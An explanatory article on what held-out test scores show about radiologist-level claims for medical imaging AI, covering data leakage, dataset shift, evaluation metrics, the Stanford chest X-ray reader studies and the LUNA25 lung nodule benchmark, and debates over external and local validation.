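# Radiologist-Level Claims from Held-Out Test Data: What They Show About Clinical Competence

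## What a held-out test measures

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. Since 2017, research groups have reported AI models that read these images at least as accurately as radiologists. Many of these reports concern chest X-rays, for which hospitals have released large public collections of images. The evidence is often a score on a held-out test set, meaning images that the developers kept out of training and used only to measure the finished model. These images usually come from the same hospitals as the training images. Researchers disagree about how much a good score on such a test shows about competence in a clinic.

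### What a radiologist does and what a classifier does

A radiologist's work on a chest X-ray begins with a request from another doctor. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, recommends that the request give the patient's signs and symptoms, and suggests that it include a specific question. The radiologist's report should address the question or explain what prevents an answer, compare the image with relevant earlier examinations, and end with an "impression" that gives a specific diagnosis where possible, a list of candidate diagnoses where appropriate, and any further tests that would settle the diagnosis.

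An image classifier does a much narrower job than a radiologist. It is a neural network that takes in the pixels of an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each finding on a fixed list, such as pneumonia, fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. Developers read each number as the probability that the finding is present. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that its outputs move closer to the labels attached to the training images. The model in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is typical of its period. It covered nine findings and used images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, far below the resolution that radiologists use.

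The classifier in that study had no access to the patient's history. This matters for pneumonia because, as Zech and colleagues point out, signs on the X-ray are necessary for the diagnosis but not sufficient. The patient must also have suggestive symptoms. A classifier's "pneumonia" output is therefore closer to "this image looks like images labeled pneumonia" than to a diagnosis.

### Training, tuning and test sets

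A model's score on its own training images is a poor guide to how it will perform on new ones. A large network can memorise its training images, including irrelevant details, and then fail on new images, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network's weights and the tuning set to make choices about training, such as when to stop and which candidate model to keep. They use the test set only at the end. Zech and colleagues, for example, put 70% of the patients from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) into training, 10% into tuning and 20% into testing.

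Many papers call the tuning set the "validation" set. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) discourage the word in the reporting guideline *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* because a doctor may take "validated" to mean someone has checked the model against the truth. They prefer "internal testing" for a test on images held out from the training data and "external testing" for a test on images from another institution.

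The guideline also says that developers should generally divide the data by patient, not by image, so that one patient's images don't appear in more than one part. Dividing by image could easily separate images of the same patient, because public collections often hold several per person. The NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection, for example, has 112,120 images from only 30,805 patients. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on that collection to decide whether two images showed the same person. It was right for about 96% of pairs. A version of the network still recognised 86% of same-person pairs when the two images were taken twelve years apart, apparently from the shape of the lungs and ribs.

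If a patient with a long-standing condition has one X-ray in the training set and another in the test set, a classifier can score well on the second by recognizing the patient, without detecting the condition. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* lists patient overlap as a separate fault from duplicate images, since the patient's anatomy is enough for a match. The review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which Yagis and colleagues split the same brain-scan data in two ways. Accuracy was 94% when slices from one person's scan could fall in both the training and test sets, but 66% when each person's slices stayed together.

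### What the score guarantees

*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains the statistical guarantee that a clean division between training and test data provides. If a finished model was developed without using the test set, and the test cases (images with their labels) are a random sample from some population, then the model's error rate on the test set is an unbiased estimate of its error rate across that population. Over many such samples, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out.

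The estimate also gets more precise as the test set grows. If the true error rate is *e* and the test set has *n* cases, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*), which is at most 0.5/√*n*. Halving the uncertainty requires four times as many cases. About 10,000 cases are enough for 95% confidence that the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true one.

For rare diseases, the total number of test cases is misleading, because the share of diseased patients that a model catches depends only on the diseased cases. Zech and colleagues' Indiana test set had 3,807 images, but only 39 were labeled as pneumonia, so each of those accounted for 2.6 percentage points of that share. Several images of one patient are also not independent, so a test set with many images from few patients is less informative than its size suggests.

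A held-out test estimates accuracy on the population its test cases came from. That population depends on which hospitals, scanners and years the data came from, and on the rules for including patients. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives an example from dermatology. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it already looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy-confirmed labels represents suspicious lesions, not skin lesions in general. A held-out test on that dataset estimates accuracy on suspicious lesions, and its statistics do not justify extending the estimate to other lesions.

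A held-out test score measures how often the model's output agrees with the labels, whatever their source. In several large chest X-ray collections, software extracted the labels from written radiology reports, so the score estimates how often the model would agree with that software's labels on new cases from the same population.

Reusing a test set makes its results less reliable. If developers score twenty models on one test set, each with a 95% confidence interval, on average one interval will miss the true value. This is manageable if the models were fixed in advance, because the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that the worst estimation error across *k* models then grows only in proportion to √(log *k*). That condition fails when developers look at the scores, change the model and test again, or publish the best of many attempts. The best score then overstates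 performance, sometimes substantially. Public test sets are vulnerable to this because many groups work on the same images.

It is less clear how much harm reuse does in practice. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that on heavily reused collections of photographs, the ranking of models has held up well from one collection to another, but absolute accuracy has not, even between similar collections. This is only partly reassuring for a radiologist-level claim, which compares a model with people, because the stable rankings compare models with each other.

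### How a new hospital can break the guarantee

A hospital that buys the model will use it on its own patients, whose images may differ from those of the test population. The disease may also be more or less common among them, and the labels may mean something different. Statisticians call any such difference a dataset shift.

Images differ between hospitals because scanners, settings and protocols vary, and because patients differ in age, sex and build. Castro and colleagues call the first acquisition shift and the second population shift; many other researchers use "covariate shift" for both. In the simplest case, the correct reading of each image stays the same, and the new hospital has more images of a kind that was scarce in training. A good model may cope with that, but Castro and colleagues stress that there is no guarantee it will cope with kinds of image that were absent from the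 training data.

Prevalence shift is a change in how common a disease is among the patients tested. It can happen without any change in how diseased or healthy chests look on the images. The model then catches the same share of diseased patients and clears the same share of healthy ones, but the probability that a positive result is correct can change drastically, as the arithmetic below shows. Prevalence probably rarely changes alone, since a hospital with more disease often has sicker patients as well.

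Two hospitals may label the same image differently because their labels mean different things, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift. Zech and colleagues labeled an X-ray from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned the finding as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the NIH labels. They think this partly explains why 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled with pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, and they attribute the rest of the gap to a sicker population. Castro and colleagues see no general remedy for annotation shift other than revising the labels.

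A change in disease frequency and a new scanner need different remedies. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that rescaling the model's outputs can often correct for a change in disease frequency. The same rescaling may make the model much worse if the cause is a new scanner. The two are hard to tell apart from the outputs alone, since a new scanner can raise the model's scores in much the same way as an increase in disease. The hospital cannot check the error rate directly either, because new patients arrive without labels.

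### The measures, and why disease frequency matters

To turn a probability into a decision, the user picks a threshold and calls every case above it positive. Each case then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP) and false negatives (FN) among patients who have the disease, true negatives (TN) and false positives (FP) among those who do not. Four of the usual measures follow from these counts:

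- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of diseased cases that the model calls positive.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of disease-free cases that it calls negative.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of positive calls that are correct.
- F1 score = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity), the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity.

Plain accuracy, the share of diagnoses that are correct, is a poor measure of performance when a disease is rare. If 1.2% of patients have pneumonia, a program that labels every patient negative is 98.8% accurate.

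Sensitivity and specificity each look at one group of patients only, so they do not depend on how large that group is. PPV mixes the two groups. Writing *p* for the prevalence, meaning the share of patients who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The numerator of positive predictive value is the share of all patients who are true positives, and the denominator adds the share who are false positives. For example, two hospitals might each apply a model with 95% sensitivity and 25% specificity to 10,000 patients. That trade-off might suit a screening programme designed to miss few cases.

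| | 1.2% have the disease | 34% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 120 | 3,400 |
| True positives (95% of these) | 114 | 3,230 |
| Patients without the disease | 9,880 | 6,600 |
| False positives (75% of these) | 7,410 | 4,950 |
| PPV | 114 / 7,524 = 1.5% | 3,230 / 8,180 = 39.5% |
| F1 score | 0.03 | 0.56 |

Both columns describe the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity. About 1 in 66 of its positive calls is correct at the first hospital, and about 2 in 5 at the second. These round numbers are close to what Zech and colleagues measured for one pneumonia model at the NIH and Mount Sinai. The F1 score also rises, from 0.03 to 0.56, because it is calculated from PPV and sensitivity. F1 scores from two collections are therefore comparable only if the disease is about equally common in both.

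The remaining measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one diseased and one disease-free case in which the diseased case has the higher score. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would produce, 0.75 means the diseased case scores higher in three pairs out of four, and 1 is perfect. Like sensitivity and specificity, AUROC does not change when only the disease frequency changes, which is one reason researchers favour it.

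The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases, and nobody can act on a ranking alone. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, the order of the cases and the AUROC stay the same, but at the old threshold the model calls more of the healthy patients positive. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a consortium's recommendations for testing image-analysis software, advises researchers to fix one threshold before computing any measure that depends on it, since choosing the threshold afterwards to suit each measure inflates the results. A comparison with radiologists usually needs a threshold too, because a radiologist's report normally commits to a reading rather than giving a score between 0 and 1.

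## The case that a held-out test can show radiologist-level skill

A reader study can show whether radiologists do better than a model on the same held-out images, which the model's test score alone does not show. Researchers give the images to the model and to a group of radiologists, mark both against the same reference standard, and test whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. A Stanford University research group published three such studies on chest X-rays between 2017 and 2019, and put "Radiologist-Level" in the title of the first.

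### The argument

The argument starts with disagreement among radiologists. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) point out that pneumonia often looks vague on an X-ray, overlaps with other diagnoses and can resemble harmless abnormalities, so radiologists vary considerably in diagnosing it. Hospitals already accept this variation. On this view, if a model agrees with a panel of radiologists at least as often as another radiologist does, it reads the images at least as well as the person who would otherwise read them.

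The design also rules out two easy explanations for a good score. The model cannot have memorised the test images, because the developers kept them out of training. The score also does not merely reflect agreement with labelling software, because radiologists look at the test images afresh and set the reference standard. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) called the earlier NIH collection problematic as a benchmark because software had extracted its test labels from reports.

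The model and the radiologists both see only the image, so the group thinks the held-out test probably understates what both could do. A statistical test then guards against a result that comes from a lucky sample of images.

The last part of the argument is practical. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that two thirds of the world's population lacks access to radiology diagnostics. Where nobody is available to read an X-ray, a model that matched even an average radiologist would be a large improvement.

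### CheXNet and its three versions

CheXNet was a 121-layer neural network that took in a frontal chest X-ray and output the probability of pneumonia. The group started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on ChestX-ray14, the NIH's collection of 112,120 images with labels derived from radiology reports. Few of those images are labeled positive for pneumonia, so the group gave errors on positive images more weight. The weight on each class was the share of images in the other class. If 1.2% of the images are positive, the rate Zech and colleagues found in the NIH data, an error on a positive image counts about 80 times as much as one on a negative image.

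The test set had 420 images. Four radiologists at Stanford, with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, labelled each image independently for all 14 findings in the NIH collection. One of them was a specialist in chest imaging. They had no information about the patients or about how common each disease was.

The group posted the work as a preprint in November 2017 and had revised it twice by the end of December. The three versions differ in ways that affect what the result means.

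The first version describes a random 80/20 split of the data and does not mention separating it by patient. Images of one person could therefore have been on both sides of the split, and Packhäuser and colleagues later showed that a network can recognise a patient from a chest X-ray. The second version describes a split by patient, with 28,744 for training, 1,672 for tuning and 389 for testing, and no overlap.

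In the second version, the group marked each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and marked the model against the majority vote of each of the four possible groups of three. The model's AUROC was 0.828. The group then plotted the model's sensitivity against its specificity at every possible threshold as a curve, and each radiologist as a single point. All four points lay below the curve, so for each radiologist there was some threshold at which the model had the same specificity and higher sensitivity. The abstract therefore stated that CheXNet exceeded the average radiologist on "both sensitivity and specificity". It gave no confidence interval, and the developers had not fixed these thresholds beforehand.

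The third version replaced that phrase in the abstract with a claim about the F1 score, and added a statistical test. CheXNet's F1 was 0.435 (95% confidence interval 0.387 to 0.481), and the radiologists' average was 0.387 (0.330 to 0.442). Rajpurkar and colleagues reported a difference of 0.051 (0.005 to 0.084), slightly more than the 0.048 between those two scores, and called it statistically significant because the interval excludes zero. The best of the four radiologists scored 0.442, above the model, and the other three averaged about 0.37.

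The interval comes from the bootstrap, a method that draws many new samples from the test images, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference on each. The spread of results measures how much the difference depends on which images were in the test, but not how much it depends on which radiologists took part. The choice of radiologists could matter a good deal, because there were only four and one of them outscored the model.

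The scoring in the third version is also odd because a quarter of each radiologist's score measured agreement with CheXNet, the model they were being compared with. According to the project's web page, the Stanford ML Group had five sets of labels, one from each of the four radiologists and one from the model. It scored each set against the other four and averaged the four F1 scores. CheXNet was therefore scored only against radiologists, while each radiologist was scored against the other three and CheXNet.

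Including the model's labels among the references used to score the radiologists narrowed the model's lead. The F1 score equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and swapping the reader and the reference only swaps FP and FN. A radiologist scored against the model therefore gets the same F1 as the model scored against that radiologist, and those four scores average 0.435. The radiologists' overall average was 0.387, so their average against one another must have been about 0.371, because (0.435 + 3 × 0.371) / 4 = 0.387. Removing the model's labels from the references would have widened the gap to about 0.064.

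The calculation also shows that the result measured agreement between readers. CheXNet agreed with the radiologists about pneumonia somewhat more than they agreed with each other, though agreement was low in both cases. An F1 of 0.435 between two readers means that fewer than half of their combined positive calls matched. The result is real evidence about agreement and fits the argument above quite well, but it is much weaker evidence about which patients had pneumonia.

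### The peer-reviewed successor

A year later, the same group published a larger study in *PLOS Medicine*, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018). They tested a successor model, CheXNeXt, on all 14 findings and fixed several weaknesses of the preprint. Three specialists in heart and chest imaging, with an average of 15 years' experience, set the reference standard by majority vote. The readers were six fully qualified radiologists and three senior trainees from three institutions. The reference standard did not use any answers from the readers or the model.

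The group also changed the training, because it now treated the NIH labels as partly incorrect. They first trained a set of networks on the original labels and used the networks' combined output to relabel the training images. A finding was marked as present if either the original label or the combined output was positive. They then trained new networks on the revised labels and averaged the outputs of ten of them. The relabelling improved performance on 11 findings and worsened it on three.

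Radiologists gave yes-or-no answers, which do not produce an AUROC directly, so the group estimated one by fitting a smooth curve through the nine readers' points. They used 99.6% intervals instead of 95% ones to allow for the 14 comparisons. The table gives six of the 14 results.

| Finding | Radiologists' AUROC | Model's AUROC | Difference (99.6% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.808 | 0.862 | 0.053 (0.003 to 0.101) |
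| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.888 | 0.831 | −0.057 (−0.113 to −0.007) |
| Emphysema | 0.911 | 0.704 | −0.208 (−0.508 to −0.003) |
| Hiatal hernia | 0.985 | 0.851 | −0.133 (−0.236 to −0.055) |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0.897 | 0.806 | −0.091 (−0.198 to 0.016) |
| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 | 0.028 (−0.087 to 0.125) |

CheXNeXt was significantly better than the radiologists on atelectasis and significantly worse on cardiomegaly, emphysema and hiatal hernia. The difference was not significant on the other ten findings. Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that the model had reached radiologist level on 11 of the 14 findings.

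That count is generous, because a test that finds no significant difference may have had too few cases to detect one. On fibrosis the radiologists led by 0.091, a wider margin than on cardiomegaly, but fibrosis counted as a match because the interval just included zero. To show that the model is as good as radiologists, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance and then show that the true gap was smaller. Pneumonia, the subject of the 2017 claim, was also among the ten. The model led by 0.028 on pneumonia, but the data were compatible with anything from a clear deficit to a clear advantage.

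Other results in the paper favour the model. Across all 14 findings, its answers matched the specialist panel's 83% of the time on average, compared with 68% for the qualified radiologists. It caught 75% of masses and the radiologists caught 50%, with similar specificity (91% and 93%). Part of that gap arose because the radiologists often wrote "nodule" where the panel had written "mass". Both are lumps in the lung, and they differ in size. When the researchers merged the two categories, the radiologists' sensitivity rose to 67%, against 72% for the model.

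The radiologists took an average of 240 minutes to label the 420 images, or about 34 seconds per image, and the model took 1.5 minutes.

The group chose the test images so that each finding appeared in at least 50 of them according to the original labels, rather than sampling the hospital's patients at random. This was a sensible way to get enough cases of rare conditions to compare sensitivity. But the PPV and F1 scores from such a set do not apply to a hospital where those conditions are rare.

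### The expert comparison in CheXpert

The 2019 study introduced CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. The training labels again came from reports, but for the test set Irvin and colleagues drew 500 examinations at random, one per patient, and had eight radiologists label each one independently. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the reference standard, and the other three were the readers. Because the group did not select images by finding, this set was closer to the hospital's mix of patients than CheXNeXt's was.

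The group compared the model with the three radiologists on five findings chosen for their clinical importance and frequency, which did not include pneumonia. For cardiomegaly, fluid in the lungs (edema) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), the model's curve lay above the points of all three radiologists. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, it lay above the points of two. For atelectasis, all three radiologists did better than the model. In CheXNeXt, by contrast, atelectasis was the only finding on which the model did better than the radiologists.

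Irvin and colleagues also scored the majority vote of the three readers. The model did not beat that vote on cardiomegaly, edema or pleural effusion, the three findings on which it had beaten each reader individually. A majority vote cancels out individual errors, so it is harder to beat than any single reader. Irvin and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference between the model and the radiologists, and list this as a limitation. With only three readers, beating each of them is at most suggestive evidence of radiologist-level skill.

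*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) still uses the same test set, with a cleaner scoring method than CheXNet's. It scores each of the five panel radiologists against the other four, counts a finding as present only if at least three of those four saw it, and keeps the model out of the reference standard.

### The same kind of claim in 2025 and 2026

The networks in these studies are old, but researchers still make the same kind of claim, and some recent claims rest on much better evidence. The best example comes from CT screening for lung cancer, where the task is to judge whether a small lump, or nodule, is malignant.

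*Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation* (Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of LUNA25, a public competition for AI systems that estimate the risk that an indeterminate lung nodule is malignant. The competition was organised from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Teams developed their systems on 4,069 scans from a large American screening trial. The organisers then tested the systems on 468 nodules from three European screening trials and picked the one with the highest AUROC. Radiologists read 300 of the same nodules, of which 100 were malignant. On those 300, the winning system had an AUROC of 0.78 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.84), and the 65 radiologists averaged 0.70 (0.65 to 0.74; p = 0.001). According to Radboudumc's *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists*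 (2026), the system outscored 62 of the 65 individually.

This study improves on the chest X-ray studies in several respects, including a reference standard that does not depend on anyone's reading of the image. *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy* reports that laboratory examination of tissue confirmed the malignant nodules and that the benign ones had remained stable over time. For the American scans, the protocol specifies a median follow-up of at least six years for benign nodules. A system can therefore be right when every radiologist is wrong, which is impossible when a panel of radiologists defines the answer.

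The test was also external. The training scans came from 33 American centres and the test scans from other countries, so a system that relied on quirks of the American scanners would probably have scored lower. Stricter handling of the test data also strengthened the evidence. Under the LUNA25 rules, each team could try its system up to 15 times on a hidden tuning set but submit only one for the final test. The systems ran on the organisers' platform, so no team ever had the test images.

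The readers' task was closer to a clinical decision than ticking items on a list of findings. According to LUNA25's *Reader Study*, each reader had the scan, the patient's age and sex, and the nodule's volume and diameter. They gave a risk score from 0 to 100 and chose between a return to regular screening, a short-term follow-up scan and immediate referral. The scores let the organisers calculate a radiologist's AUROC from that radiologist's own answers, without fitting a curve through a group of readers as the CheXNeXt study had to.

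The organisers deliberately chose hard cases. All the nodules measured between 5 and 15 millimetres, and the benign ones matched the malignant ones in size. Larger nodules are more often cancer, so without this matching a system could score well largely by measuring them. *External test of a deep learning algorithm for pulmonary nodule*, an earlier study of the same three European trials, tested a system trained on the American data both with and without size-matching. Without matching, its AUROC on nodules of this size was 0.90 to 0.95, depending on how soon the cancer appeared, according to Applied Radiology's *AI Deep Learning Model Boosts Accuracy in Lung Nodule Risk Assessment*. On size-matched nodules it was 0.79. The AUROC of PanCan, a standard risk formula, fell from between 0.86 and 0.91 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

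A high AUROC may therefore reflect an easy set of cases. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.975 for its system on held-out scans from the American trial, against a mean of 0.89 for 12 radiologists. Both numbers are far above the LUNA25 results, but they don't show that the system is better than the LUNA25 winner, or that the 12 radiologists are better than the LUNA25 readers. Only the gap between model and radiologists on the same cases is informative, and even that can change with the difficulty of the cases. The paper's p-values, reported as below 0.0001, are also weaker evidence than they look. They come from a t-test on 5,000 bootstrap resamples, and if the test counts each resample as a separate observation, drawing more resamples can make the p-value as small as one likes.

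The LUNA25 organisers chose the winner by its score on the 468 test nodules, which included the 300 they then used to compare it with radiologists. Because the winner was the best of many entries, part of its score is probably luck. Each team had only one submission, which limits this effect, and I expect that correcting for it would narrow the 0.08 gap but not close it. The organisers could have avoided the problem by choosing the winner on the 168 nodules that the radiologists did not read, but that choice would have been less reliable.

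Peeters and colleagues found that the system identified 12% more malignant nodules than the radiologists at the same specificity, and produced 20% fewer false positives at the same sensitivity. These comparisons depend on setting the system's threshold to match the radiologists' performance, but a hospital would have to choose its threshold before seeing any results. A third of the nodules in the reader study were malignant, compared with 9% in the American training data, so the PPV in a screening programme would be lower for both the system and the radiologists.

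### What the proponents concede

The researchers who made these claims were fairly open about their limits. In the CheXNeXt study, Rajpurkar and colleagues note that neither the readers nor the model had the patient's history or earlier images, and that both saw only the frontal view, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a view from the side. The readers saw images at a resolution of 1,024 pixels and the model at 512, while hospitals usually display more than 2,000. The group argues that these restrictions made the estimates conservative for both sides. That may be true of each score, but the gap between them could still change without the restrictions, because a radiologist can use a patient's history and a network that accepts only an image cannot.

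Rajpurkar and colleagues also concede that their reference standard was expert opinion. The three specialists had no CT scans, laboratory results or tissue samples to check their readings against. The group says it aimed to compare an algorithm with individual non-specialist radiologists, judged against a specialist panel's interpretation, and that comparison with confirmed diagnoses was outside the study's scope. They add that pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration all appear as cloudy areas in the lung, although the NIH collection labels them separately, and that clinical information is needed to tell which cloudy areas are pneumonia.

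Rajpurkar and colleagues also concede that their readers had to mark every finding in an image whether or not it mattered to the patient, which radiologists do not do in ordinary practice. A radiologist who leaves out a trivial finding has not necessarily made an error, but the omission would count as one in the study. The paper's example of a finding that is not always clinically important is atelectasis, the only one of the 14 findings on which the model significantly beat the radiologists.

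All the images in the CheXNeXt study came from one institution, and the group left performance elsewhere to future work. They said the algorithm might benefit patients once researchers had tested it prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrive. The LUNA25 organisers took a similar position eight years later, with stronger evidence. Their protocol, *Benchmarking of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists for Lung Cancer Screening in CT* (2025), excludes how a system would fit into a radiologist's work and how radiologists would respond to its output. When Radboudumc announced the result in July 2026, it added that further prospective studies were needed before hospitals could use such systems in routine care.

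## The case for asking more than a held-out test

Researchers who think a held-out test is not enough disagree about what to add. Some ask for a test on images from other hospitals. Others want every hospital to test the system on its own patients and keep testing it. The most demanding say that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, and that only a trial in patient care can show whether a system is any good. These positions rest on different worries, so someone can hold one and reject another.

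### Testing on images from other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), the journal version of their pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues point out that a test set predicts performance elsewhere only if it resembles the data there. A held-out test catches overfitting, but developers usually draw the training and test images from one pool, so a model that relies on a quirk of that pool still does well on the test. Zech and colleagues therefore treat failure at a new hospital as a separate problem from overfitting.

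Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist, makes a similar argument about labels in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). If one procedure labels both the training and the test images, its mistakes go unnoticed, because a model that has learned them is marked correct for repeating them. A test set with separate labels protects against this. The Stanford reader studies had one, so the objection applies less to them, but their test images still came from the same hospitals as the training images.

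Inspecting the model would not reliably expose these flaws. Medical guidelines for older statistical models ask researchers to list every variable and its weight so that others can judge whether the model makes sense. The network in the pneumonia study had 6,963,081 parameters, and Zech and colleagues describe the available tools for explaining its predictions as inexact. They conclude that developers should test on images from a varied collection of hospitals, because otherwise doctors may believe a system is more accurate than it is. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) call such testing, known as external validation, essential to reliability and want journals to make it a benchmark for publication.

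The best reply is that an external dataset is an arbitrary sample too. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, observe that researchers often choose external datasets because the data are available, whether or not they represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the system. According to *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), a result on one dataset supports a claim about a wider population only under assumptions about what that population is and how the dataset came from it. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) therefore describes the useful test as one on new data that represent the target population.

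External scores can also be hard to interpret. A model may score higher on external data than on its own hospital's data if its own hospital's labels are noisy and the external set consists of clear cases that a doctor picked by hand. It may score lower if the patients at the new hospital are more alike, which makes them harder to rank. External tests will also not reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that has learned to spot the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, the ones who need the diagnosis.

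These weaknesses are no reason to prefer an internal test, which shares them and has others. They do mean that an external test is better at showing that a model is bad than at showing that it is good.

### Testing at every hospital, repeatedly

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that no number of outside hospitals settles the matter. They write about all models that predict a diagnosis or outcome, and give three reasons:

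- Patients differ between hospitals, even between hospitals of the same type with the same rules for including patients.
- Measurements differ, because hospitals use different scanners and doctors judge subjective signs differently. Even a better measurement can make a model less accurate if its developers used a poorer one.
- Patients and measurements both change over time, so every model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one.

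They conclude that a validation study shows how a model performed in one place and period, and that nobody can truthfully call a model "validated". The most favourable case they can think of is a model that has done well on recent data from tens of varied hospitals, with little difference in performance between them. They would find that reassuring, but it would not guarantee that the model works at the next hospital. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) warns that people may also wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use.

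Van Calster and colleagues expect a model's calibration to fail before its ranking of patients by risk does. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the disease. If doctors take a biopsy whenever the predicted risk of serious prostate cancer reaches 10%, a model that overstates the risk will cause many unnecessary biopsies, even if it ranks the patients perfectly.

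In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) question whether a model should have to work everywhere. They argue that this demand often produces systems that are mediocre at many hospitals instead of strong at one. In their hypothetical example, hospital A builds a system that successfully predicts which patients will catch a contagious infection. The system fails at hospital B because B lacks A's policy on antibiotic use, but that gives A no reason to stop using it. Futoma and colleagues would rather have developers find out how, when and why a system works. At a minimum, they want it to perform well on new patients at the hospital that uses it.

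Youssef and colleagues propose that each hospital test the system on its own data before deployment and repeat the test at intervals, as software companies already do with their own models. Their example is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the hospital software company Epic sold to many hospitals. Later studies found it much less accurate than Epic had reported, and Epic said it would tune a new version to each hospital. Youssef and colleagues' position on external validation is a little unclear. Their preprint, *All models are local* (2023), concludes that it "may not even be necessary", while the journal version calls it insufficient. Van Calster and colleagues want more external studies as well as local ones.

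Radiologists have begun to make the same case. In *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, Navarro-Ballester (2026) describes deployment as a continuous process in which a hospital regularly reassesses a system and often has to retrain it.

The argument is strongest for models that take in records of what hospital staff do, such as which tests they order. Youssef and colleagues acknowledge this, and both the infection example and the sepsis model are of this kind. The argument is weaker for image classifiers, which receive only pixels, but it still applies because X-rays carry traces of local practice, including the make of the scanner. Futoma and colleagues accept that a single system might work broadly in some kinds of imaging, such as diagnosing diabetic eye disease, but add that imaging is not immune.

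The main objection to asking for more is the time it takes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group, usually the patients with the disease. If 1.2% of X-rays are positive for pneumonia, as in the NIH labels, a hospital needs about 8,300 X-rays to find 100 positive ones. At the speed of the radiologists in the CheXNeXt study, one radiologist would need about 80 hours to label the set, and a panel of three would need about 240 hours in total. Breast screening finds cancer in only 0.3% to 0.7% of women, so finding 100 cancers takes between 14,000 and 33,000 examinations. A hospital could save time by labelling a selected sample, but it would have to repeat some of the work whenever the software or the scanners changed.

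Large teaching hospitals may have the staff for local validation, but most other hospitals probably do not. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that neglecting data-poor regions may worsen global health inequity. Those regions include many of the places where, according to proponents of radiologist-level models, nobody is available to read an X-ray. A strict local validation requirement could keep the models out of the hospitals with the most to gain.

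Youssef and colleagues suggest that a hospital without past data can run the system in "silent mode", where it reads each new case, nobody acts on the output, and staff later compare the output with the diagnosis. They add that even a small amount of local data can help to adjust a model. That is plausible, but measuring the model's error rate precisely takes more data. *Generalization in medical AI* (2023) treats recurring local validation as one of several levels, for use where a hospital has local data and labels.

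A local test can also miss local shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and their patients had different rates of pneumonia. A model that used the type of machine to predict pneumonia would pass a test at Mount Sinai but make errors when the hospital replaced its machines. Testing at other hospitals could reveal the problem beforehand, which is a good reason to test both locally and elsewhere.

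### Testing whether patients benefit

Hospitals buy these systems to improve care, which an accuracy test does not measure. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) uses the term "implementation gap" for cases where systems do well in testing but fail to produce the expected results in practice. This happened with earlier software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. American screening programmes adopted it widely in the 1990s and 2000s after good test results, but it did not bring the expected benefit and may have done harm.

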